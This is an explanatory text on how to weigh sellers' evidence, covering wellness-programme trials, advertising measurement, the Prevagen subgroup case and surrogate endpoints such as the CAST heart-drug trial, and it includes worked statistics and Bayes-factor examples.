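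Jones and colleagues compared their trial's results with 112 earlier estimates of wellness programmes' effects on medical spending and absence. Of these, 94 (84%) fell outside the trial's 95% confidence intervals. Confounding probably explains many of these discrepancies, but it cannot explain them all, because 21 of the 22 earlier estimates from randomised trials also fell outside the intervals. Publication bias is another likely cause. Using the 40 earlier studies that gave enough detail to check, Jones and colleagues estimated that non-significant results were only about a third as likely to be published as significant ones.

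The trial leaves open the possibility that the programme saved money. With the most extreme bills capped, the interval for first-year medical spending runs from a saving of $21 a month per employee with access to an extra cost of $55. The programme cost at least $152 per employee with access that year. A saving of $21 a month would be $252 a year, or about $1.66 per dollar spent, so the data rule out the famous $3.27 but not a modest profit. An assistant should tell an employer that large savings are unlikely, which is a weaker claim than that wellness programmes do not work.

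### The same data without the control group

Most earlier studies had no randomised control group. To see what they would have found without one, Jones and colleagues ignored their own control group and compared employees who took part in the programme with those who could have but did not. They made this comparison first with the raw figures and then with statistical adjustment. An algorithm chose the adjustment variables from a long list that included earlier values of the outcomes, age, sex, race, pay, answers to the health survey, and combinations of these.

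They then estimated the effect of participating by comparing the randomised groups. Medical bills averaged $10.80 a month higher in the iThrive group than in the control group. If access alone changes nobody's bills, the whole difference comes from the roughly 60% of insured employees who participated, so the average effect per participant is $10.80 ÷ 0.6, or about $18 a month.

| First-year outcome | Participants minus non-participants | The same, adjusted | Randomised estimate | The same, adjusted |
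|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$18 | +$52 |
| Gym visits per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Ran in a local race | +5.9 points | +2.4 points | +0.3 points | −1.1 points |
| Left the job | −8.0 points | −6.3 points | −2.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Ever had a health screening | +7.3 points | +6.1 points | +6.0 points | +5.6 points |
| Thought management made health a priority | −0.4 points | −0.7 points | +8.7 points | +7.7 points |

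None of the randomised estimates in the first four rows differs significantly from zero, whereas the raw comparison shows a clear benefit in every one. For medical spending, the decomposition from the start of this report gives:

−$137 = $18 + (−$155)

The $18 is the average effect on participants, and the −$155 is the selection bias. A bias of that size is plausible, because participants were already spending $115 a month less than non-participants before the programme began. The −$155 is imprecise, since medical bills vary enormously and the randomised estimate of $18 has a standard error of $79. The adjusted estimates are more precise, and the adjusted observational estimate of −$104 lies outside the 99% confidence interval of the adjusted randomised estimate.

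A vendor who had only the first column could make an impressive claim using accurate numbers. A saving of $137 a month is about $1,650 a year, and the programme cost $271 per participant, so the apparent return is about $6 for every dollar spent. After adjustment, it is still about $4.60. The Bayes factor of such a comparison is close to 1, because a programme with no detectable benefit can easily produce the same result.

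So much adjustment probably helped so little because people joined or stayed away for reasons that nobody had written down, though we can't confirm this from the records. The figures on leaving the job suggest one such reason. An employee who already planned to quit had little reason to sign up for fitness classes, and no survey question about smoking or cholesterol would reveal that plan.

The last two rows of the table are a warning against too much suspicion. On health screenings, the naive comparison was nearly right, because the programme directly provided the screening and the effect was real. On opinions of management, it missed a real benefit altogether. The likely reason is that the offer of a wellness programme improved everyone's opinion, including that of people who declined it, so participants and non-participants looked alike. (If so, the randomised figure of 8.7 points overstates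 the effect of participating, though not the fact that the offer had one.)

### A second trial, by two of the original researchers

Two of the three researchers behind the $3.27 figure later ran a trial at 160 worksites of BJ's Wholesale Club, a US chain of warehouse stores, and reported it in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019). They randomly assigned 20 sites, with about 4,000 employees, to receive a programme of eight modules on topics such as nutrition, exercise and stress. The other 140 sites, with about 29,000 employees, received no programme. Randomising whole sites allowed for colleagues influencing one another, which could have hidden an effect in the Illinois study.

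After 18 months, two of 80 outcomes had improved significantly. At the sites with the programme, 69.8% of employees said they exercised regularly, compared with 61.9% at control sites, and 69.2% said they were actively managing their weight, compared with 54.7%. But the programme had no significant effect on body mass index, blood pressure, cholesterol, any of 38 measures of medical use and spending, absence, job tenure or performance. Fewer than half the employees took the surveys and screenings, so the health results are less certain than those on spending, which came from insurance records. MedCity News (2021) reported that health outcomes, spending and staff retention still showed no significant difference after three years.

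The two trials covered very different workforces, a university's staff and a retailer's mostly hourly-paid employees, which makes it harder to dismiss either result as peculiar to one workplace. J-PAL points out that the people with most to gain, such as those with poor health habits, may not have taken part, so a programme that recruited them might do better. A vendor who makes that argument needs a trial of such a programme to support it.

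### The same error in advertising

Advertisers are also buyers, who pay a platform to show their adverts and want to know how many extra sales result. The usual evidence compares people who saw the advert with people who did not. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, explain why these groups differ. People see an online advert only when they are online, which is also when they are more likely to shop online. The delivery system learns which users tend to buy and shows them the advert more often. Rival advertisers' bids also affect who sees it.

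Gordon and colleagues used data from 15 US campaigns that advertisers had run on Facebook as randomised experiments. They discarded each control group, just as Jones and colleagues did, and tried to recover the experimental result with standard statistical methods. In half the campaigns, every method misjudged the percentage increase in purchases by a factor of three. Most errors made the adverts look more effective than they were, but some made them look less effective.

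Fifteen campaigns is a small sample, and Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) cautioned that it was not chosen to be representative. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments representative of large US campaigns on Facebook. This time they had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of who would respond. They tried two methods, matching and double machine learning. Matching compares users who had a similar predicted chance of seeing the advert. Double machine learning trains one model to predict who sees the advert and another to predict who buys, then measures how the two models' errors are related. The table gives the median "lift", the percentage by which the advert raised each outcome among people who saw it.

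| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. An automatic auction determines who sees each advert, and platforms do not normally store all the information it uses. The phrase "adjusted for thousands of variables" should therefore reassure an assistant only if those variables include whatever determined who got the product.

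Dividing a seller's figure by three or five would not correct it, because the size of the error varies and its direction sometimes reverses. The medians are a better starting point. If a platform compares people who saw an advert with people who didn't and reports that the campaign raised purchases by 60%, an assistant can note that the median increase in the experiments was about 5%. That benchmark comes only from advertisers who chose to run experiments, and results for others may differ.

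### When non-randomised studies come close to trials

Wellness programmes and online adverts are hard cases. In medicine, researchers have often come closer to the randomised answer by using existing records to imitate a target trial, the idea behind ROBINS-I. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* describes the largest organised test of this approach, RCT-DUPLICATE, in which researchers tried to reproduce 32 randomised trials using US insurance claims. They picked trials whose treatments, entry criteria and main outcome the claims data could capture, so the method was tested fairly but under favourable conditions.

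The project needed definitions of success. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes*, a later study that adopted them, lists these three among others:

- Statistical agreement: both estimates, with their confidence intervals, fall on the same side of "no effect".
- Estimate agreement: the observational estimate falls inside the trial's 95% confidence interval.
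- Standardised difference agreement: the gap between the two estimates is no larger than chance would often produce. In symbols, |Z| < 1.96, where Z = (trial estimate − observational estimate) ÷ √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors.

A meta-analysis of studies that imitated trials in this way, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, found estimate agreement in 69% of comparisons and standardised difference agreement in 79%. It also cites an earlier review in which well-conducted observational studies and trials differed by only 8% on average. The record is weaker in cancer research, where *Target trial emulation in oncology* found that 9 of 21 attempts met both the statistical and estimate criteria, and 3 met neither.

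These percentages call for some caution, because two imprecise estimates can "agree" while supporting opposite decisions. In the Illinois figures for adjusted medical spending, for example, the standard errors are $59 and $62, so Z is 156 ÷ 86, or about 1.8. That counts as standardised difference agreement, although one estimate implies a return of $4.60 per dollar and the other implies a loss. The two estimates fail the test of estimate agreement. The Z calculation is only approximate, because the formula assumes two separate sets of people, which these are not.

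The meta-analysis also cites work by Hemkens and colleagues, who found that 16 observational studies published before the corresponding trials markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment. Similarly, a buyer usually has a seller's comparison but no trial to check it against.

Much of the disagreement between studies and trials in RCT-DUPLICATE came from differences in design, such as a study addressing a slightly different question from the trial. In the cancer studies, the attempts that met both criteria had reproduced a median of 80% of the trial's entry conditions, compared with 52% for the rest. Drug studies can also compare people who take one drug with people who take another for the same illness. Both groups have seen a doctor and accepted treatment, so they are probably more alike than employees who join a wellness programme and those who turn it down.

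### What to ask about users and non-users

The table sets out the questions an assistant should ask when a seller compares users with non-users.

| Question | Answer in the cases above | Answer that should restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what decided who got the product? | The employees themselves, or a system built to find likely buyers | A lottery, or something unrelated to the outcome, such as the order in which sites came up for a scheduled upgrade |
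| How did the groups compare beforehand? | Participants already spent $115 a month less | Similar levels and similar trends over several earlier periods |
| Whom does the seller count as a user? | People who completed the screening | Everyone who started, including those who gave up |
| What did the non-users do? | They turned down a free programme with paid time off | They chose another product for the same need |
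| Did the adjustment cover the reasons for choosing the product? | No, despite a long list of variables | Yes, with good measurements from before the choice |
| How has the method fared against trials of similar products? | Badly | It has usually come close |

A good answer to the first question settles most of the matter. If there isn't one, the second question is often the most practical, because a seller with "after" figures usually has "before" figures too. In Illinois, subtracting the earlier gap of $115 from the later gap of $137 would have left an apparent saving of only $22 a month, well within the trial's margin of error. Subtraction isn't always enough, though. Fifteen of the medical-cost studies that Baicker and colleagues collected had before-and-after figures for both groups, and they still showed large savings on average. An assistant should trust a comparison more if the groups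 were similar beforehand, but that similarity doesn't rule out a difference that was about to appear, such as a new illness or a plan to quit.

A study does not have to pass on every row. The stricter of the two maths software studies did not use a lottery, yet it came close to the Tennessee trial. An assistant should discount such evidence moderately and say which answer is missing so that the seller can supply it.

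Sometimes the buyer can create better evidence. A company with 50 offices could buy a programme for 25 of them, chosen at random, and compare the two groups a year later. Several large advertising platforms offer experiments at no charge. But results can be too noisy to be useful, and even with more than 3,000 insured employees, the Illinois researchers could not measure medical spending precisely. A small firm would learn almost nothing about its own spending from such a trial and would do better to rely on existing large ones.

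## Cherry-picked results: the Prevagen memory supplement

Comparing wellness participants with non-participants failed because employees chose whether to join. Quincy Bioscience, which makes the memory supplement Prevagen, avoided that problem by running a randomised, placebo-controlled trial. The trial found no significant benefit overall, but the company picked out favourable results from parts of it and advertised Prevagen as "clinically shown to improve memory". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, and New York's attorney general sued the company, and the lawsuit has made far more of the trial public than a buyer normally sees.

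Prevagen's original active ingredient is apoaequorin, a protein first found in a jellyfish. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2017), the FTC put US sales from 2007 to mid-2015 at $165 million after refunds. A month's supply of the regular strength cost about $24 to $59.

### The Madison Memory Study

The company's own synopsis, *Madison Memory Study* (2016), says the trial ran from December 2009 to April 2011 and lists a Quincy employee as principal investigator. The participants were 218 adults aged 40 to 91 who had reported memory concerns. They were randomly assigned to take 10 mg of apoaequorin or a placebo every day for 90 days, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. The appeal brief from Quincy Bioscience (2025) describes nine computerised tasks covering skills such as verbal learning and working memory. Participants did them at the start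 and on days 8, 30, 60 and 90. The main outcome was the change in scores by day 90, according to *Review of Supplements That Patients Commonly Report Using for Dementia*, which also reports that three people took the product for every two on placebo.

The group taking Prevagen did not improve significantly more than the placebo group on any of the nine tasks. How much this counts against the product depends on how likely the trial was to detect a benefit. With roughly 131 people on Prevagen and 87 on placebo, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 0.39 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to the 65th percentile. It would have missed a benefit half that size about 70% of the time. A large improvement over three months is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

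The FTC alleged that after this result the researchers ran more than 30 further analyses, splitting the participants into smaller subgroups for each task. Most of these also found nothing. CSPI's *Prevagen*, an article from a US consumer group, reports three significant results. The most important subgroup was the roughly 100 participants who had scored between 0 and 2 on the AD8, an eight-question screening test for cognitive impairment. Those scores indicate normal ageing or very mild impairment.

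The company also published a journal article with a separate weakness. ADDF, a foundation that supports research on Alzheimer's drugs, noted that the article compared each group with its own starting scores. The apoaequorin group had improved by 10% to 16%, which was statistically significant, and the placebo group by 3% to 8%, which was not. These results do not establish that the groups differed, because one group can narrowly pass a significance test and the other narrowly fail it even when chance could easily explain the gap between them. The main advantage of randomising people is that the groups can then be compared with each other, and the article did not make that comparison.

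### How the advertising used the trial

In the television advert that the FTC (2017) filed with its complaint, an announcer said that Prevagen "has been clinically shown to improve memory" while a bar chart appeared on screen. On its website, the company described a large placebo-controlled study of 218 adults and claimed significant improvements in learning and word recall. It also claimed that Prevagen "improved memory for most subjects within 90 days". A reader would naturally take these as results for all 218 people.

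A chart on the labels, website and television adverts showed recall improving over the 90 days. The FTC alleged that the company had removed day 60, one of the four time points. The Prevagen group's scores had fallen between days 30 and 60, and by day 60 were slightly worse than the placebo group's. Prevagen also had no significant advantage over placebo on the task in the chart. Yet in an infomercial that ran from 2013 to 2015, Mark Underwood, the company's president, said that the benefits appeared after one month and kept growing in the second and third.

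An assistant with only the advert would see that the trial was randomised, double-blind and of reasonable size, which are all good signs. RoB 2's domain on selection of the reported result covers cherry-picking, but the assistant would need the trial's analysis plan and its other results to apply it.

### What US law requires of a health claim

An advert is deceptive under the FTC Act if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their actions, such as whether they buy. It counts as misleading if the seller lacks adequate support for the claim. For health claims, the FTC explains in its *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the support must be "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Experts in the relevant field determine what that requires, so the standard varies with the claim and does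 not always call for a randomised trial.

An advertiser who says that science has established a claim must also "possess the level of proof claimed in the ad". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Summary Order* (2019) applied this rule to the Prevagen case. "Prevagen improves memory" and "Prevagen is clinically shown to improve memory" are therefore separate claims, and an assistant should assess them separately. The second can be false even if the supplement works, because the seller may have exaggerated the evidence.

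### The company's defence

Quincy Bioscience argues that the subgroup was the right group to examine. It sells Prevagen to healthy adults with ordinary age-related forgetfulness, and the people who scored 0 to 2 on the AD8 fit that description better than the full sample. Participants took the AD8 before they started the supplement, so the supplement cannot have affected who was in the subgroup. The company also says the trial's protocol planned for 100 participants, which matches the subgroup's size. It says its labels have disclosed since 2020 that the evidence comes from subgroups.

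The company also points to 1998 guidance in which the FTC described a flexible standard and told advertisers to consider all the evidence. The company cites studies in rats and dogs, research on vitamin D (which it added to Prevagen in 2016), and several human studies without a placebo group, one of them by an independent Japanese company.

Some of this is reasonable. Using a trait recorded at the start is the proper way to define a subgroup, and a supplement could help people with mild forgetfulness but not those with more serious problems. But the company's synopsis gives the trial's objective as testing Prevagen in "community dwelling adults", with no mention of an AD8 limit. Janet Wittes, a biostatistician who testified for the government, said all the available evidence suggested the company chose the subgroups after examining the data. She compared this to picking the winner of a horse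 race after the race. She added that even if the company had planned the subgroups, it needed a statistical correction for running so many tests, and it made none.

The other evidence adds little support. People often do better on a memory test the second time, and in the Madison study even the placebo group's scores rose. In a study without a placebo group, that rise would look like an effect of the supplement. As for vitamin D, the company never tested the new formula, and its own nutrition expert conceded that the studies had not shown that vitamin D improves memory in the general population.

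### The court case

The lawsuit began in January 2017, and that September the district judge dismissed it, largely because the subgroup results showed some improvement. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wrote that the judge had acknowledged not fully understanding this kind of analysis. The appeals court later struck the group's brief because of a judge's potential conflict of interest. In February 2019 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit revived the case. It reasoned that if the trial showed no significant benefit overall, as the government alleged, the claim about "most subjects" was undermined.

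The case went to a jury in 2024. Its verdict is easy to misreport, because the jury answered several different questions about eight advertising statements. In its *Memorandum and Judgment* (2024), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York summarised the findings:

- None of the eight statements had competent and reliable scientific evidence behind it.
- Two were materially misleading: that Prevagen reduces memory problems associated with ageing, and that it is clinically shown to do so.
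- All eight had a tendency to deceive.

The jury rejected only the charge that the other six statements were materially misleading, though Quincy Bioscience calls them "acquitted" and the judge used similar language. An assistant that told a user "the company won on six of its eight claims" would leave out that the jury found no adequate evidence for any of them. It would also be wrong to report that a court had proved Prevagen useless. The jury decided that the claims lacked support, and the judge noted that no evidence showed Prevagen or the statements had caused harm or economic injury.

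In November 2024 the judge ordered the company to stop using all eight statements and any similar ones. A further *Order* in December confirmed that the ban applied nationwide. The judge noted that the company had kept using the statements after the trial, but he refused to impose financial penalties, partly because of evidence that the defendants had intended no harm.

The company appealed, and both courts refused to suspend the ban during the appeal. Three appeal judges heard the case on 26 February 2026. Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II*, a law firm's account of the hearing, describes arguments mainly about New York's fraud statute, the national reach of the ban, and financial penalties. The judges appear not to have ruled by early December 2026. If the company wins on those points, it may be able to use some of the statements again, but the clinical trial results will not change.

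### The Bayes factor of a selected result

An assistant can estimate how much weaker a favourable result is as evidence when the seller has selected it from several. Suppose a trial has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the product works as hoped. If the product does nothing, the usual test has a 5% chance of a significant result. Half of that chance is in the favourable direction, so the chance of a false success is 2.5%. If the seller names one test in advance and it succeeds, the Bayes factor is 80% ÷ 2.5% = 32, meaning the success is 32 times as likely if the product works as hoped as it is if the product does nothing.

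Now suppose the seller runs k tests and shows only a favourable one. The buyer learns only that at least one test succeeded, so the Bayes factor becomes:

Bayes factor = (1 − 0.2^k) ÷ (1 − 0.975^k)

The table starts from a 20% belief that the product works.

| Tests run | Chance of at least one success if the product works | Chance if it does not | Bayes factor | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
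| 1, named in advance | 80% | 2.5% | 32 | 89% |
| 10, best one shown | nearly 100% | 22% | 4.5 | 53% |
| 30, best one shown | nearly 100% | 53% | 1.9 | 32% |

With thirty tests, a useless product is slightly more likely than not to produce a success, and so the success says very little.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that a working product would have an 80% chance of passing each one. Prevagen's tests were not independent. The same people did all nine tasks, and the two favourable subgroups overlapped, according to the campaign group Truth in Advertising in *Best Reader Tips of 2021*. Overlap makes tests tend to succeed or fail together, so thirty of them give fewer than thirty separate chances of a lucky result. If they behaved like five independent tests, the Bayes factor would be 8.4 instead of 1.9, and an assistant that counted thirty independent tests would judge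 the evidence too harshly.

But overlap between subgroups also makes several successes weaker evidence than they seem. Thirty independent tests of a useless product would produce 0.75 false successes on average, and three or more only about 4% of the time, so three would be mildly surprising. If the subgroups shared many members, however, one group of people who happened to do well could account for all three.

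The simplest version of the correction Wittes had in mind divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of thirty tests would have to meet a threshold of 0.08% instead of 2.5%. This keeps the chance of any false success at or below 2.5% without requiring an estimate of how much the tests overlap. A subgroup result that met this standard would deserve to be taken seriously, even if it came from a company selling the product.

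The table also describes a buyer who has seen only the favourable result. Someone who has read the court papers knows that the main comparison failed. If the trial had 80% power, that failure has a Bayes factor of 20% ÷ 97.5%, or about 0.2, which lowers a 20% belief to about 5%. If the benefit is too small for the trial to detect reliably, the failure lowers the belief only to about 15%. A favourable subgroup could raise these figures somewhat, but multiplying the two Bayes factors would count the same participants twice.

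Even a starting probability of 20% may be too high. The FTC alleged that the company's own safety studies show that the stomach quickly digests apoaequorin like any other dietary protein, and that no study shows it reaching the human brain. The company's website cited measurements of the protein in dogs' spinal fluid. When the Bayes factor is close to 1, the answer depends mostly on this kind of background knowledge.

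### Selecting among whole trials

A seller can also run several trials and publish only the successful ones. The best-known study of this is *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by Turner, Matthews and colleagues, which is also discussed in the section on GRADE. It analyzed 74 antidepressant trials by comparing journal articles with the FDA's files. In the journals, 94% of the trials looked positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's files.

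In the same data, 97% of the trials that the FDA judged positive led to a favourable article, as did 31% of the others. A favourable article therefore had a Bayes factor of about 3.2 (the ratio of the unrounded percentages) as evidence that the FDA had judged the trial positive.

Turner and colleagues still found that every drug beat placebo when they combined all the trials in the FDA's files. The average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 in the journals. An assistant that dismissed the drugs because the companies had hidden trials would therefore have been badly wrong. Reducing the published figure by a quarter would have been about right on average, but the published figures exaggerated the benefit by 11% to 69% depending on the drug, so the same reduction would not have suited them all.

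### When silence is bad news

Paul Milgrom, an economist, argued in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that buyers can protect themselves by assuming the worst about anything a seller leaves out. Suppose four companies sell sleep aids that add 0, 10, 20 and 30 minutes of sleep a night. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it, and buyers know this. If all four kept quiet, buyers would expect the average, 15 minutes. The companies with 20 and 30 minutes would therefore gain by publishing. Buyers would then expect only 5 minutes from the two silent companies, so the one with 10 minutes would publish as well. Only the company whose product adds no sleep would stay silent, and buyers would infer from its silence that the product doesn't work.

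The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has evidence. Suppose half of all sellers have never tested their products, and that these products are as good on average as the tested ones. The companies with 0 and 10 minutes can now stay silent and be mistaken for untested sellers. A buyer should expect about 12 minutes from a silent seller, which is only slightly worse than the 15-minute average. Treating silence as proof of failure would be unfair to small companies that could not afford a trial.

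Buyers also need to know what a full disclosure would contain. Quincy Bioscience did present some results, and a television viewer had no reason to suspect that there were nine tasks or that the day 60 results were missing. Finally, the argument assumes that sellers can withhold evidence but cannot misstate it. This assumption requires someone to enforce the rules, and in this case nearly eight years passed between the complaint and the ban.

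### What an assistant can look up

An assistant can learn more from a seller's silence by finding out what evidence exists, starting with trial registers. An entry for a completed trial shows that the seller has results, which rules out the innocent explanation that it never tested the product. ClinicalTrials.gov also keeps earlier versions of each entry, so an assistant can check whether the main outcome changed after the trial began. For approved drugs, the FDA publishes many of its reviews, which often discuss trials that were never published in a journal.

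Supplements rarely have such a file, because US law lets companies make claims like "supports memory" without the FDA's approval. For Prevagen, the best substitutes are the court papers and the company's own documents. An assistant could use them to make several checks:

- Compare the stated aims. The synopsis gives the aim as improving "quantitative measures of cognitive function", whereas the abstract of the journal article, *Effects of a Supplement Containing Apoaequorin on Verbal Learning in Older Adults*, gives it as improving verbal learning and working memory. The narrower version may have an innocent explanation, but only the original protocol could settle it.
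- Count the opportunities for a lucky result. Nine tasks at four follow-up visits already make 36 possible comparisons, before anyone divides the participants into subgroups.
- Match the people in the claim to the people in the result. The adverts cited 218 adults, but the favourable findings came from about 100 or fewer.
- Look for a second trial. A company that finds a promising subgroup can recruit new people of the same kind and name one outcome in advance, and a success would then earn the full Bayes factor of 32. In the account of its research that it gave the appeal court in 2025, Quincy Bioscience describes no second placebo-controlled trial of apoaequorin in people.

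If these searches find nothing, an assistant can ask the seller for the protocol and a table of every outcome at every time point. A company that has run a trial already has both and can easily send them. If it refuses, Milgrom's argument applies much more strongly, because the assistant now knows that the evidence exists and that the seller chose to withhold it.

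## A surrogate endpoint: heart-rhythm drugs and the CAST trial

Quincy Bioscience at least tested memory, which its customers hoped to improve. Other sellers test something quicker or cheaper to measure and leave the buyer to assume that the real benefit will follow. Doctors made that assumption about a group of heart drugs in the 1980s. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, attribute thousands of deaths to it.

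People who have had a heart attack often get extra heartbeats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that such irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death, particularly sudden death. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well. The FDA approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. Nobody had yet run a trial to see whether the drugs helped these patients live longer.

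### What the trial found

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), it enrolled people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Their average age was 61, and their arrhythmias caused few or no symptoms. The researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats one of the drugs could suppress, and gave them either that drug or a matching placebo. The drugs therefore worked, as judged by the marker, in the patients who were assigned to take them.

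In 1989 the researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide comparisons early, after 33 sudden deaths on the drugs and 9 on placebo. These comparisons involved 1,498 patients: 432 on encainide and 425 on its placebo, and 323 on flecainide and 318 on its placebo. The final analysis, which Journal Watch summarised, appeared in 1991. After an average of ten months, the deaths were:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
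|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the risk of death, causing about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Later results showed that moricizine also raised the risk of death.

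Doctors could hardly have discovered this from their own patients. A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected about 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them, and would have had reason to attribute each death to the patient's existing heart disease. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so they would not have alerted doctors either.

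### Why a good predictor can mislead

A marker that predicts an outcome in untreated people can still be a poor guide to a product's effect on that outcome. This can happen in three main ways.

First, the marker may not be on the causal path. A heart attack damages heart muscle, and that damage might cause both the extra beats and the sudden deaths. If so, suppressing the beats would not improve survival.

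The product may also affect the outcome in ways that don't involve the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 randomised trials of older ways to lower cholesterol, including diet, hormones and several drugs. On average, cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality was 1% higher.

Finally, the marker may capture only part of the effect, which can hide a benefit as well as a harm. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gives the example of smoking as a marker for lung cancer. Smoking could be a fair marker for comparing anti-smoking courses, since they work by getting people to smoke less, but it would be useless for judging a pill that prevented lung cancer in people who kept smoking, because the pill could save lives without changing how much they smoked.

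The 1991 analysis of CAST called the cause of the extra deaths unknown, but the second mechanism must have played some part. A marker off the causal path would explain why the drugs failed to save lives, but it wouldn't explain the extra deaths.

### The Prentice criteria

Prentice proposed a strict definition. A marker is a surrogate for an outcome only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out four criteria for checking this. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and let f stand for a probability distribution:

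1. The treatment changes the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment changes the true outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. For anyone who knows the surrogate, the treatment adds nothing to the prediction: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The fourth criterion matters most. For the heart drugs, it would require that a treated and an untreated patient with the same history of extra beats face the same risk of death. The criterion is not met if a drug changes that risk in any way other than through its effect on extra beats.

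The criteria are hard to use in practice. The second requires proof that the treatment affects the true outcome, and anyone who has that proof no longer needs a surrogate. The fourth requires researchers to show that there is no difference, and a non-significant result cannot show that. Statisticians have tried instead to estimate the share of the treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate. This estimate can exceed 100%, so it is not really a share. It was 134% in two large ovarian cancer trials that Buyse and colleagues analysed.

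### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the worst case the "surrogate paradox", in which the treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate helps the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that frequent extra beats do cause deaths, raising a patient's risk of death from 2% to 10%. A drug cuts the share of patients with frequent extra beats from 50% to 10%, but it also raises every patient's risk by 6 percentage points through another mechanism.

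| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent extra beats | 500 patients, 50 deaths (10%) | 100 patients, 16 deaths (16%) |
| Few extra beats | 500 patients, 10 deaths (2%) | 900 patients, 72 deaths (8%) |
| All patients | 1,000 patients, 60 deaths | 1,000 patients, 88 deaths |

The drug prevents 32 deaths by suppressing the extra beats but causes 60 by the other path, so 28 more people die than on placebo. Someone with only the marker data and the placebo group's death rates would have predicted 28 deaths on the drug instead of 88. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die in both groups, so checking that the marker predicts death would not expose the problem. The fourth Prentice criterion would, because patients with few extra beats have a 2% risk of death on placebo and 8% on the drug.

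Even a strong correlation between a marker and an outcome doesn't guarantee that the marker will correctly show whether a treatment helps. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) works through a case in which the marker predicts the outcome perfectly within both the treated and untreated groups. If the line relating marker to outcome is steeper for treated people, a treatment can still improve the marker while making the outcome worse.

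### Comparing trials instead of patients

A more practical approach is to collect many randomised trials that measured both the marker and the outcome. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, distinguish a patient-level association, where people with a better marker do better, from a trial-level association, where treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more. A buyer needs to know whether the trial-level association holds.

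To answer it, researchers plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the marker along one axis and its effect on the outcome along the other. They then fit a line and calculate R²:

R² = (covariance of the two effects)² ÷ (variance of the effects on the marker × variance of the effects on the outcome)

An R² of 1 means that the points lie exactly on the line, so you can calculate the effect on the outcome from the effect on the marker. An R² of 0 means that the line doesn't help you predict the effect on the outcome.

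Breast cancer is a contrasting case. Some patients take drugs before surgery, and if no remaining cancer is found at surgery, doctors call this a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those who had this response were less than half as likely as the others to suffer a relapse or similar setback at any given time. But the trial-level R² was 0.03, which means that how much a treatment raised the response rate was almost no help in predicting how much it delayed setbacks.

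One likely reason is that patients with less dangerous tumours tend to do well on both measures whatever drug they get. This is confounding again, between the marker and the outcome, and randomising the treatment does not remove it. Doctors may also react to the marker by giving stronger treatment to patients who still have cancer after surgery, which narrows the later difference in survival.

Survival without a relapse was a much better surrogate for overall survival in a different group of breast cancer patients, those taking drugs that target the protein HER2. In eight trials with 21,480 patients, its trial-level R² was 0.85.

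A surrogate's R² can also fall over time. In an analysis of ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease worsened predicted survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Better treatments had become available for patients whose cancer had worsened, so survival depended less on the first drug.

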